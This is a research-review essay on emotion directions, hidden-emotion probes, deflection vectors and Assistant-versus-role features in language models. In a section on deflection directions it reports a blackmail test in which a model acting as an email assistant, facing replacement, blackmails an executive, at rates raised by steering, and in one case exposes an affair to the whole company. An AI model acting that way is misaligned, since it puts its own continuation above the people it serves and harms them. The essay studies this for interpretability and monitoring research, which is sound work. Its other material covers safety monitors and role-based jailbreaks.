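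One experiment measured the emotion directions at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" direction rose at the colon in all eight cases, even after a user complained that the last response had been a waste of time. A direction that only registered emotions already in the text shouldn't rise there, because nobody has said anything loving at that point.

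Sofroniew and colleagues then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. The average reading over the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reading at the colon and 0.59 with the reading at the user's full stop. Readings at the two positions hardly correlate with each other, so the user's turn must hold some information about the reply that the colon lacks. One likely reason is that the replies return to the user's trouble, as when the Assistant tells someone who has lost a job that it's a rough situation after fifteen years.

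The high correlation could also partly reflect the Assistant's usual manner. If the Assistant is always loving and never furious, readings at the colon and in the reply will correlate across emotions even without any plan for this particular user. A better test is to compare two prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose, most of all at the colon, so the readings there depend on the specific prompt.

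Activation along the direction had already risen during the user's own message, even though the user feels great and the text describes nobody as terrified. This is hard to explain if the direction tracks either the speaker's emotion or an emotion depicted in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as the model's assessment of the situation. An emotion direction can therefore reflect what someone feels or what emotion the situation warrants, depending on the passage.

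### One speaker, two people

The idea that these directions encode the speaker's emotion explains the results less well when one person describes two others. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which person A has one emotion and person B another, followed by a sentence that mentions both again. When a word like "her" referred to the calm person, activation along the "calm" direction was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while activation along the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The speaker was the same throughout, so activation along a direction that encoded only the speaker's emotion should not depend on which person the word refers to.

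The model seems to store each emotion with the person who has it and retrieve it when that person is mentioned. This fits the shared-concept reading, but it also fits the depiction reading, because the text stated both emotions outright.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the directions local, meaning they follow whichever emotion matters for the current words. They say the directions track a character's emotions while Claude is writing a story and may return to Claude's own at the end. A monitor that averages a cruelty or fear direction over a whole reply would mix signals from the character with Claude's own.

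### Two speakers, two emotions

None of these experiments varies the speaker and the bearer independently. For that, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each of them an emotion at random, so that an excited human might meet a melancholy assistant. They then built four directions for every emotion:

| | The human's emotion | The Assistant's emotion |
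|---|---|---|
| **Read from the human's turns** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Read from the Assistant's turns** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

To isolate fear in the bottom left cell, for example, the researchers average activations over the Assistant's turns in every dialogue where the human is afraid, and compare this with dialogues where the human feels something else. The Assistant's own emotions are random, so they should average out, leaving the information about the human's fear that is present in the Assistant's turns.

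If the model represented the Assistant's fear separately, the two directions in the right-hand column should be alike. If it used one direction for any fear in the conversation, all four should be alike. If the direction depended on whether the frightened party was speaking, the two directions on each diagonal of the table should be alike.

The direction for the Assistant's emotion on its own turns was similar to the direction for the human's emotion on the human's turns. The two "other speaker" directions also resembled each other. Directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular between the "current speaker" and "other speaker" groups. Both groups arranged the 171 emotions in much the same way, but given Hollowell's result, this similarity is weak evidence.

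Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced the human and the Assistant with two generic characters. They found the same pattern, both in bare transcripts and when the whole dialogue was a story told by the Assistant, so the directions are not specific to the Assistant. Because every line of the story is in the Assistant's turn, "present speaker" there must mean the character whose line the model is writing.

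The original story-derived directions were closer to the present speaker's directions than to the other speaker's. Across 6,300 transcripts of the model's own responses, readings from the story and dialogue methods had an average correlation of 0.65. On a smaller set of emotional prompts, the two methods agreed much less on "loving" and "calm" than on most emotions. A researcher monitoring calm in an assistant would therefore get different readings depending on which method they used.

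### The speaker or the current subject

The two-speaker results support the speaker reading less strongly than they appear to, because many characters in the stories never speak. If the "present speaker" direction resembles one built partly from descriptions of actions, such as Priya drumming her fingers, it probably isn't restricted to speakers.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a pattern that explains this better. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters, each in four sentences that imply one of fifteen traits, such as patience or bravery. They then trained a probe that could learn several directions for the same trait. It learned one set for the character being described and another, nearly unrelated set for the previous character. Only the user speaks in these prompts, so two sets of directions can arise without a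 change of speaker.

The same two sets appeared whether the user and the Assistant took turns describing characters or describing themselves. The sets that Sofroniew and colleagues assign to the present and other speaker may therefore represent the person being described now and the person described before. Emotional dialogue doesn't easily distinguish these interpretations, because people mostly express their own feelings during their own turns.

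Suppose the tenant is afraid but doesn't say so, and spends a whole turn describing how pleased Mr Harrow is with himself. A direction that tracks the present speaker should register fear, while one that tracks the current subject should register pride. In the passages about two people, the direction switched while the speaker stayed the same, which is evidence that it tracks the current subject. But Bogdan and Lindsey studied a different model, and character traits rather than emotions, so the match with Claude is only suggestive.

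Their work also shows that a model doesn't necessarily use all the information a probe can find. They replaced the activations on one character's sentence with activations from a prompt where that character was tall, and the model became more likely to report a tall character in the list. Making the same replacement on the *next* character's sentence had almost no effect, although a probe could read the earlier character's trait there. The model did use this information for some comparisons, such as whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Similarly, a direction for the user's fear on the Assistant's tokens might help produce the Assistant's reaction but not be used to answer "How is the user feeling?"

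This evidence favours a narrow version of the shared-concept reading, in which one direction represents fear in whoever the current passage is about, whether the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. The speaker reading remains possible for dialogue. The evidence rules out the simplest form of the depiction reading, which can't explain why there are separate directions depending on whose turn it is.

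### What could still be specific to the Assistant

The case against the Assistant reading is good for these directions, but it doesn't extend to everything in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues say they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant, and their method would remove one obvious kind. Suppose the activations on a frightened Assistant's turn are the sum of a part that represents fear and a part that represents the speaker as the Assistant. The second part is the same whether the Assistant is frightened, proud or bored, so subtracting the average over emotions removes it. The remaining fear part would look the same for any speaker, even though the model could still combine the two parts to work out whose fear it is. *Many Are My Names*, which uses a sparse autoencoder instead of subtraction, did find a core of Assistant features that characters in generated stories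 lack.

Whether a direction responds more to harm aimed at the assistant or at someone else may also depend on the layer. Ferrara presented the same 20 insults and threats, word for word, as aimed at the assistant, at a coworker, or at the user by their partner, with neutral requests in the same three settings as controls. In Qwen2.5-32B, the pain direction responded most to harm aimed at the assistant in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. It did so in 6 of 28 layers in one smaller model and 3 of 32 in the other. From the middle of each model onwards, harm to the coworker or the user usually produced the largest response.

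A researcher who looked only at a late layer would conclude that the direction responds least to the assistant, but layer 12 of the largest model might well suggest the opposite. Ferrara used only one wording for each target, so some of the differences may come from the settings rather than the targets. Still, a null result from one layer two-thirds of the way through Claude can't show what happens in earlier layers.

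### The other speaker's feeling, or a reaction to it

The "other speaker is angry" direction may represent the reply the Assistant is about to give rather than the user's anger. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered with it after a plain greeting, Claude apologised for upsetting someone, whereas steering with the present-speaker version made Claude itself sound angry.

The directions themselves suggest the same thing. For six emotions with clear steering effects, Sofroniew and colleagues found the present-speaker directions closest to each other-speaker direction. For anger in the other speaker, the closest were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For nervousness, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which are plausible reactions to a nervous person. For fear, they included "valiant" and "vigilant" but also "paranoid", "trapped" and "afraid", so some of the other person's fear may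 carry over. The results for happiness are harder to explain as a reaction, because the closest directions were "astonished", "disgusted" and "horrified".

These overlaps are modest. The largest cosine, between the other speaker's anger and the present speaker's "sorry", is 0.355, so the "sorry" direction accounts for about an eighth (0.126) of the anger direction's squared length. Across all 171 emotions, intense feelings in one speaker tended to go with milder ones in the other (correlation −0.47). There was no such relation for pleasantness.

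The dialogues could have created some of this. Each speaker's emotion was assigned at random, but a model wrote the lines, and it may more readily write an apologetic AI facing an angry human than a gleeful one. In that case the Assistant's turns in the "angry human" dialogues contain too many apologies, and averaging won't remove them. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this problem and reply that Claude wrote the dialogues, so any bias might reflect what Claude expects people to feel. But that wouldn't make the direction a representation of the other person's anger. The researchers could have a judge score the emotions each speaker actually shows, then balance the dataset by those scores.

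Even with a balanced dataset, a direction that seems to encode another character's fear may instead encode the model's reaction to it, because the model may prepare a reaction on every turn. Suppose a frightened tenant says the same words to two landlords, Mr Harrow, who gloats, and a kind one, who reassures her. If the direction encodes her fear, it should be about equally active during both replies. If it encodes a reaction, it should be active during the kind landlord's reply and much weaker during Mr Harrow's.

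### Own conduct and expectations of others

The emotion study varies which person has a feeling while someone talks. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) ask a related question about decisions: does a model represent its own generosity separately from the generosity it expects of others? They used a version of the persona-vectors pipeline on Qwen 2.5-7B, with 50 moral dilemmas and five pairs of opposed instructions for each trait. They derived one direction from instructions to be altruistic and another from instructions to expect altruism from others. They built a similar pair for forgiveness.

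The tests were economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another agent. Steering with the altruism direction raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Sun and Zhang then gave the money to the other agent and had the model predict its own share. The expectation direction changed these predictions more than the altruism direction did, and more reliably moved them the intended way. Sun and Zhang found the same for forgiveness and concluded that the two kinds of direction are partly distinct.

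This is only half of a crossover, because Sun and Zhang show that the expectation direction is better at changing predictions but don't report whether the altruism direction is better at changing the model's own gifts. The expectation direction could just be stronger. They multiply both directions by the same coefficient without first making them equally long, so a longer direction changes the activations more. They also don't report the angle between the two directions, which would have been a useful check.

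The instructions also blur the contrast between self and other. Three of the five altruism instructions are about giving advice or advocating actions, including one that asks for whatever would most benefit others regardless of the cost to "the person taking the action". A model can follow that instruction by telling someone else to be generous. The "own behaviour" direction therefore mixes being generous with recommending generosity, while the expectation direction comes from making predictions about people. Some of the difference between the two directions may reflect the difference between recommending and predicting rather than between self and other.

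The result also depends on what is measured. In one game, steering a model towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving to a judge, but the model sent less money to a partner who had cheated it. Its answers described rebuilding trust in small, careful steps. A judge that read only the justification would miss the drop in the money sent.

A cleaner version would keep the action fixed and swap the agents. In one set of passages, the model would give half of its $100 to the other agent, and in the other set, the other agent would give half to the model. The experimenter would scale the two resulting directions to the same length, use each to steer both the model's gifts and its predictions, and look for the full crossover.

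## Looking for a state the speaker has but does not express

Suppose the tenant is frightened of Mr Harrow but tells her daughter a bedtime story about a delighted bear, in a cheerful voice and without mentioning anything frightening. If a probe could still detect fear from the activations on her words, it would be tracking the fear she has, since neither her subject nor her manner conveys any. The two-speaker dialogues can't show this, because their speakers display the emotions they have. Someone monitoring a chatbot would want such a signal too, since a cruel character can sound kind when promising to restore the heating.

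### Five kinds of scene

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 15 emotions. Every scene in their dataset opens with a preamble that gives a character an emotion and a reason for it. The character then speaks, in one of five conditions:

| Condition | What the character says | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Lines that show the emotion | 71.3% |
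| Hidden | Lines that show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Neutral topic | Ready-made, unemotional conversation | 38.6% |
| Story writing | A story whose characters show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussing others | Remarks on someone else's emotion, neutral about the character's own | 82.6% |

They pooled the five conditions and trained one linear probe on activations from the character's turns. The probe has a set of weights for each emotion and picks the emotion with the highest score. They measured accuracy on the 10 percent of the data they held out. Guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

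The bedtime story corresponds to the story-writing condition, where the probe correctly identified the teller's emotion three times out of four. However, the probe did better when characters were discussing somebody else than when they were openly showing what they felt. This is odd, because a probe that detects the speaker's state should do better when the speaker's words match that state.

### The failure on natural documents

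Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents and chat logs. The passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and activation was very low overall. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they do not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

The unemotional passages are weaker evidence than they seem. A probe for unexpressed fear should respond to text that doesn't sound afraid if something earlier in the document gives the speaker a reason for fear, and someone who reads only a snippet can't check whether it does.

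The strongest activations can also look messy for directions that work. Hollowell checked where the story-derived emotion directions peak in Gemma-2-27b, and 51.5 percent of the peaks fell on numerals, punctuation, blank space or function words like "the", compared with 66.0 percent for random directions. When a document contained the emotion's name, the peak landed on it only 9 times out of 148, although the surrounding passages usually fit the emotion.

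The low activation is harder to explain away, since a collection that large must include many people hiding their feelings. But it is described only as "very low", with no figure for the probe or for the directions that passed. A fairer test would use novels in which the narrator reveals a character's fear and the character then hides it for a page. Human readers could label the fear, and the probe would have to detect it in the character's lines.

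### How a probe can pass without finding the state

Most of the preambles name the emotion. The prompt for the hidden condition, for example, requires the scenario to state the character's real emotion. Every later token can attend to that word, so the probe may only be detecting that "afraid" appeared earlier. The passage still depicts the fear even though the speaker's turn does not express it, so even a perfect score would not rule out that the probe tracks depicted emotion.

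The control gives two people different emotions, then swaps the emotions. In one version Sam is afraid and Robin is proud, and in the other the emotions are reversed. Both versions continue with the same story, told by Sam. The two preambles contain the same words, so a probe that only detects emotion words should give the same output for both, while one that tracks the speaker's emotion should give different outputs. The order of the names also has to vary, in case the probe is biased toward the emotion mentioned last.

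The emotion can also leak through the generator, the model that wrote the dialogues. Its prompt included the emotion, so it may have left hints despite being told not to. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues print, Cameron is desperate after a third missed promotion but stays calm while talking to a colleague, Bob. They discuss the promotion and Bob asks whether Cameron is upset, so a reader could guess a good deal about Cameron without the preamble.

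An experimenter can measure this leak by deleting the preamble and running the probe on the dialogue alone. Any accuracy above chance (6.7 percent) then comes from the wording. The experimenter can remove the leak by putting the same dialogue after each of the 15 preambles.

The neutral-topic condition comes close to that, because the generator wrote only the preamble and the conversation already existed. If the pairing was random, the conversation contains no information about the emotion. The 38.6 percent score must then come from the preamble, either because the activations keep a trace of the emotion word or because they represent the speaker's state. The other three conditions without open expression score 37 to 44 points higher. Much of that gap could come from the emotion leaking into the conversation text, although the model may also track the speaker's feelings less during small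 talk, where they are less relevant.

Using text from a second generator also helps. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion directions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, from two sets of stories, one written by each model, to separate the models' own structure from quirks of the text. Researchers could likewise train a hidden-emotion probe on dialogues written by one model and test it on dialogues written by another. This wouldn't reveal whether the probe relies on quirks that both models' dialogues share.

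Pooling the conditions can also produce a probe that detects both open and hidden fear even when the layer represents no state common to them. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 when the speaker's words sound afraid, and the second is 1 when the model is making a frightened character sound normal. Openly frightened scenes give (1, 0), scenes with hidden fear give (0, 1), and scenes without fear give (0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1) would detect fear in both kinds of scene. A probe trained only on open fear would learn weights like (1, 0) and score hidden fear at zero. Training on four conditions and testing on the fifth would expose this problem, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't report such a test.

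### Directions for deflected emotion

In the same project, Sofroniew and colleagues computed a second set of directions from the hidden condition alone. They paired each of the 15 emotions, as the real one, with each of the other 14 as the displayed one, and used 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations. They computed a direction for each real emotion from the speaker's turns, using the same method as for the stories.

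The resulting directions responded to people deflecting an emotion and didn't behave like hidden feelings, so the researchers call them emotion deflection vectors. In ordinary text, the one for anger responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they had cause to be angry. The one for desperation responded to a character who brushed off a worried question with "just family stuff". The directions for negative emotions also made words for the concealed emotion more likely, so they do encode which emotion is concealed. The directions for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people seldom hide good moods.

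Steering supports this interpretation. In one prompt, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him, and a friend offers help. Without steering, David admits he is afraid. With the fear-deflection direction added, he insists that he's "not afraid of anything". Subtracting the ordinary fear direction also removes the admission, but David then calmly explains his problem. The anger example supports the interpretation less clearly, because a betrayed husband says he is hurt when the anger-deflection direction is added.

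The deflection directions appear to represent more than the display of a milder emotion. The anger-deflection direction does lie closer to "docile" and "hurt" than to most emotions. But after the researchers removed nearly everything the story-derived directions could account for, the deflection directions kept about 80 percent of their length (64 percent of their squared length), and what remained still favoured words for the concealed emotion.

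When users insulted the Assistant, anger deflection was active during its calm reply, but the ordinary anger direction wasn't. Anger deflection stayed inactive when users described an injustice and the Assistant openly disapproved. It also rose while a model was writing a politely worded blackmail email.

Some activations are hard to explain as concealed emotion. The directions also respond to some strongly positive prompts, which Sofroniew and colleagues leave unexplained. The praise and insults they list are all about the AI, while their injustice, calm and neutral prompts are about other things, so part of the response might reflect a remark about the Assistant rather than a concealed emotion. Insults aimed at a third person, with an equally calm reply, would test that. Desperation deflection was also active while the model tried one option after another in word puzzles and programming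 problems, where it isn't obvious that anyone is concealing anything.

In another check, the blackmail test, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one version, adding the ordinary "desperate" direction raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent. Adding deflection directions had little or no effect, and Sofroniew and colleagues argue that real internal anger should have raised the rate. That prediction is doubtful, because their ordinary anger direction raised blackmail only at low strength. At high strength, the model became too angry to bargain and in one case told the whole company about the affair.

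These directions are best understood as encoding the speaker's act of not expressing an emotion that the situation calls for, which makes deflection an enacted trait. The frightened tenant deflects when her daughter asks whether something is wrong, but probably not while describing the bear.

### Stored or retrieved

The mixed probe relied on a speaker's emotion being present on every token of the speaker's turn. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the emotion may instead stay on the tokens that established it until it becomes relevant. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence because brain activity carries the mood forward, but a language model can retrieve the mood from the earlier text whenever it matters.

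It looks back through attention. Each token has a key $k$, which works like a label, and a value $v$, which is the content it can pass on. A later token $t$ issues a query $q_t$ and receives a weighted sum of earlier values. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'})}$$

If the word "afraid" in the preamble holds one unit of fear and gets a weight of 0.01 while the tenant describes the bear, her words receive 0.01 units. If the weight rises to 0.6 when her daughter asks how she feels, her answer receives 0.6 units. A probe on the story would detect almost no fear, although the model has the information throughout.

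Detecting an emotion in a token's activations doesn't show that the model stored it there. In one experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says that things with a partner have been "really hard" or "really good" and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" reading differed somewhat between the two versions throughout the party description, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. The model could have carried the mood forward or looked it up again at each word.

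Cutting attention can separate these possibilities. The experimenter gives the tenant her fear in a preamble, follows it with a ready-made story, asks her how she feels, and sets chosen attention weights to zero:

| Attention removed | If the story's tokens store the fear | If the model only retrieves it |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the preamble | Answer still shows fear | Answer loses the fear |
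| From the story to the preamble | Answer shows fear | Answer shows fear |
| Both | Answer loses the fear | Answer loses the fear |

The first row is the informative one. If fear survives in the third, the story's wording must be giving it away.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) ran ablations of this kind on names. When attention to the name was blocked but attention to the surrounding text was left intact, almost every output was a wrong name or no name, so the surrounding tokens had mostly not stored it. The exceptions were descriptions that stated correct facts about the person. Yet letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in only two layers made later copying more successful, which suggests that these tokens help direct attention even when they store nothing. In the emotion test, the second row could therefore show some loss even if the surrounding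 tokens do not store the emotion. Emotions may also differ from names, because a model has to reproduce a name exactly, whereas a rough sense of someone's mood helps it predict many words along the way.

Two studies of emotion are compatible with retrieval. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured attention while a model wrote 200 replies to emotional messages. Emotion words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. Similarity to the direction for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 on the message to 0.125 on the reply, and generally declined towards the reply's end. But the model was replying to someone else's emotion, so a decline is unsurprising with or without retrieval. High attention to the emotion words also doesn't prove that the model used those words.

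Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying a mechanism in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, which studies emotional states that remain relevant after the topic has changed. They swapped activations between nearly identical prompts to locate a small set of attention heads that route the evidence for such a state, and they reused the same heads across tasks. Switching off those heads only at the daughter's question would be a more targeted version of the test in the table's first row. If the answer lost its fear but the model could still report other facts from the preamble, that would favour retrieval.

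### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are closed, so outsiders need an open model to run the test that cuts attention. The 2026 replications mostly study the story-derived directions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that the main axis of variation tracked pleasantness in both of its models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the first part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B. Hollowell discusses the failed mixed probe but does not rerun it. No open-weight replication of the five conditions or the deflection directions seems to have appeared, so the evidence for both results comes from one closed model.

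*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracted directions for 21 emotions from six model architectures, each with and without instruction training. Those pairs would be suitable for repeating the five-condition test. If a speaker's unexpressed emotion persisted only in the instruction-trained versions, training a model to answer as one character would be a likely cause.

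## Comparing the default Assistant, a played role and a narrated character

Training a model to answer as one character may leave traces even when it answers as someone else. An experimenter can look for these traces by comparing the Assistant with a role the model plays and with a character it narrates.

Comparing only two of these conditions leaves too many possible explanations for a difference in activations. Suppose a feature is active when the Assistant replies to a tenant and inactive when the model tells a story about Mr Harrow. The two texts differ in whether the content is fictional, whether the model speaks as "I" in its own turn, and whether it is answering a user, and any of these could explain the result. Having the model play Mr Harrow separates some of them, because the played character is fictional, like the narrated one, but answers the user in the model's own turn, like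 the Assistant.

| Where a feature is active | What it may track |
|---|---|
| Assistant only | The default character |
| Assistant and played role | Speaking in the model's own turn, answering a user, or a part of the Assistant that persists in the role |
| Played role and story | Fiction, or the kind of prose that fiction calls for |
| Story only | Narration, or the request to write a story |

Features shared by the Assistant and the role are the hardest to interpret, because a feature for politeness towards users would look the same as a remnant of the Assistant that persists during the role-play.

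### Four roles and 5,000 stories

The most complete study of this kind is *Many Are My Names*, by Adelaide Danilov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. They used existing sparse autoencoders to study Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model from Google with 34 layers.

The experiment used 100 everyday user messages, such as one about a broken luggage handle, each written in 75 versions that combined 25 emotions with three targets. The user felt the emotion towards the model, about themselves, or about a third party. These messages produced 7,500 Assistant samples without a system prompt, and another 30,000 samples with a system prompt assigning one of four roles. The roles were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and a dog named Poppy.

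When a user is delighted that the airline will pay for the handle, the Assistant congratulates the user, Jamy wipes down a shelf and smiles, and the robot adjusts its optical sensors and says that joy is fascinating.

For the 5,000 story samples, each prompt asked for a story that mentions one of 200 everyday concepts and has a character who expresses one of the 25 emotions. The full dataset has 42,500 samples, each with a 50-token reply to its prompt.

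Danilov and colleagues measured the features at layers 9 (early), 17 (middle) and 22 (late). They looked at the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the model prepares its response, as well as the word "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. Their main measure is density, the percentage of samples in which a feature is active.

### Choosing and naming the features

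Danilov and colleagues used three filters to reduce the 11,755 to 31,357 features active at each layer. The first removed rare features, keeping only those with a density of at least 40 percent on one of the five boundary tokens or 60 percent on a pronoun. This threshold must have applied within a setting, since some features found only in stories passed. The second filter removed features that were about equally common in the Assistant, the four roles and the stories.

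The third was a rephrasing test. Boundary tokens come immediately after the prompt, so a feature there might only reflect the words "You are". The researchers replaced these words with "You're" or "Respond as". They also replaced the story request with "Tell a story", or with the opening of a story for the model to continue. A feature had to keep a density of at least 40 percent under each variation. Story features that met this threshold with the new request but not with the continuation went into a separate "onset-only" group. The researchers did not apply this test to the pronoun features, so those could still depend on the wording.

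The researchers then steered with each remaining feature in both directions at twice its peak activation. They used twelve new prompts: four about the Assistant's identity, four that assigned roles and four that asked for stories. For each feature, a judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared the 72 steered outputs with 36 unsteered ones and described the most coherent change. The researchers kept a feature if at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction showed the change in at least 10 of their 12 outputs. In a check of 191 outputs, a human annotator confirmed about 90 percent of the effects the judge reported, and the judge detected 98 percent of those the annotator saw.

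This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers. The features are named for their effects when used for steering, which avoids the circularity of calling a feature an Assistant trait because it is active when the Assistant speaks. A feature counts as an Assistant trait if, for example, steering with it makes an elven archivist ask whether there are any questions.

### What the roles keep

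Six trait features made played roles behave more like the Assistant without changing the roles' identities. On average, these features were active in 82 percent of Assistant samples and 57 percent of role-play samples. In stories, none of the five that could be measured was active in more than 1.8 percent of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that played roles keep a core of the Assistant's traits that story characters lack.

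The averages hide large differences between the roles:

| What steering with the feature adds | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Mentions responding to a request | 96.4% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 45.9% | 1.8% |
| Asks whether there are questions | 85.1% | 89.9% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
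| Reassures the user that it is there to help | 85.4% | 8.4% | 28.5% | 69.3% | 14.2% | 0.1% |
| Mentions having a task | 71.2% | 6.1% | 22.2% | 90.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Asks whether it could help | 52.9% | 66.8% | 49.7% | 24.2% | 5.7% | Not measured |

Averaged over the six features, the robot scores 74 percent and the dog 29 percent. Without the feature for validating feelings, the dog's average drops to 15 percent. So the robot keeps most of these traits, while the dog mainly keeps one that would suit almost anyone answering an emotional message. The 30,000 role-play samples come from only four roles, which is a small basis for a claim about roles in general.

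Five more features concern the Assistant's nature, such as being a language model. They were also common in some roles and mostly rare in stories, where one reached 21.1 percent and the others measured were at 2.2 percent or less. One of the five has no figure for stories, and neither does the last trait in the table, because both are strongest on the word "you" in the user's message, and the story requests don't address anyone.

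A broader count gave a similar result. Danilov and colleagues treated a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting. The Assistant and the roles shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the three layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared 1, 7 and 4. The roles also became less like the Assistant at deeper layers. The number of features present in the Assistant and all four roles fell from 24 to 9, while features for a role's own tone and subject matter, such as "childlike" and "dog" for Poppy, became more common.

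### Features for immersive fiction

Other features showed nearly the opposite pattern. Feature 133, at layer 9, was active in 4.3 percent of Assistant samples, 45 percent of Jane's, 97.5 to 100 percent of the other roles' samples, and every story. Feature 4360 was similar, but its density in stories fell from 100 to 20.5 percent when the model continued an opening instead of following a request, so it seems to be associated with the start of a fiction task.

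Steering with feature 133 made the text more literary, while steering against it brought back the Assistant's manner. The elven archivist normally adjusts her spectacles amid the scent of old parchment, but under negative steering she began, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Danilov and colleagues call the state behind the literary version Immersive Simulation Mode, and they don't claim that these two features fully account for it.

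The Assistant sometimes enters this state without a role or story prompt. Feature 133 was active in 23 percent of samples where the user expressed stress. When a playful user called the Assistant a "wise digital oracle", it described itself adjusting its digital spectacles and humming. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a sample without a role prompt shows the default Assistant, especially if the user is upset.

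Feature 133 might track theatrical prose rather than fiction. In the printed examples, Jamy and the robot open every reply with a stage direction, such as wiping a display case or whirring, while Jane just talks. This is consistent with the feature's lower density for Jane, which Danilov and colleagues attribute to her similarity to the Assistant. To separate theatrical prose from fiction, an experimenter could ask the Assistant to answer as itself with stage directions, and ask Jamy to answer without them.

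### Random directions and a second model

Strong steering in almost any direction changes a model's output, so Danilov and colleagues repeated the steering and labelling with 50 random directions per layer. At layer 9, 36 of the 50 passed the judge's test, so passing it is weak evidence on its own. But most of the random directions had no consistent effect across settings, and none made the output more Assistant-like at any layer. Of the selected features, 8, 5 and 2 made the output more Assistant-like at the three layers, including a group that makes the Assistant step in and comment on the task.

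These numbers are small. If the random directions that passed had Assistant-like effects as often as the selected features, the chance of seeing none would be about 6 percent at layer 9, but 51 percent at layer 17, where four of the six trait features are. Across all three layers, it would be about 3 percent. So the control supports the Assistant features as a group, but gives little support to those at layer 17 alone. Randomly chosen autoencoder features would be a harder test than random directions, because they are more likely to correspond to something the model uses.

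The replication used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with autoencoders from a different group. It found nine features for Assistant traits and identity. Their average density was 74 percent for the Assistant, 56 percent for the roles, and at most 0.1 percent for stories. One feature for immersive fiction was active in nearly every role-play and story sample and in no Assistant samples.

In ten-turn conversations with emotional users, the same feature started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. Gemma entered the immersive state immediately. In both models, the corresponding feature stayed negligible in neutral conversations.

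The pattern also appears in Llama, so it isn't specific to Gemma or its autoencoders. But the replication reused the same user prompts and thresholds, so any bias they introduce would appear in both models.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used a single direction to measure the distance between the Assistant and its roles. They had a model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, with five system prompts per role. After a judge removed replies that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining replies. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the difference between the mean activation for the default Assistant and the mean for the roles that the model fully adopted.

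Subtracting averages would give a direction even if the Assistant were an unremarkable character. The main result is that this direction closely matches the first principal component of the roles, which is the largest source of variation among them. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The default Assistant lay near one end of this component, close to roles like evaluator and consultant, while bards and ghosts lay towards the other. On the next nine components, the Assistant was much nearer the middle.

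Steering along the axis changed how fully the models adopted a role. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed it was born in São Paulo. Limiting how far activations could move from the Assistant end of the axis reduced harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of measured ability.

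Angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so the axis doesn't measure how bad a character is. A cruelty direction built by comparing a cruel role with the Assistant answering kindly will therefore include distance from the Assistant as well as cruelty. Comparing the cruel role with an equally distant kind one would remove much of the difference in distance.

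Danilov and colleagues connected the two approaches by building their own Assistant-to-role axis from 40 neutral prompts. Steering with eleven of their narrative features, including 133 and 4360, moved activations towards the roles, and steering against those features moved them back towards the Assistant. The effect was larger than the features' alignment with the axis would predict. The researchers suggest that Immersive Simulation Mode is part of what happens when a model drifts along the Assistant Axis.

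Neither group measured where narrated characters lie on an axis of this kind. Lu and colleagues found that models stay near the Assistant end when they help users with writing, whereas Assistant features are nearly absent in stories. These findings may be compatible, because writing help includes a lot of editing and advice, and each measurement averages over a whole reply. Requests for a particular authorial voice, however, moved the models away from the Assistant. Projecting each token of a narrated scene onto the axis separately would show whether the model moves away when Mr Harrow speaks and returns when the story ends.

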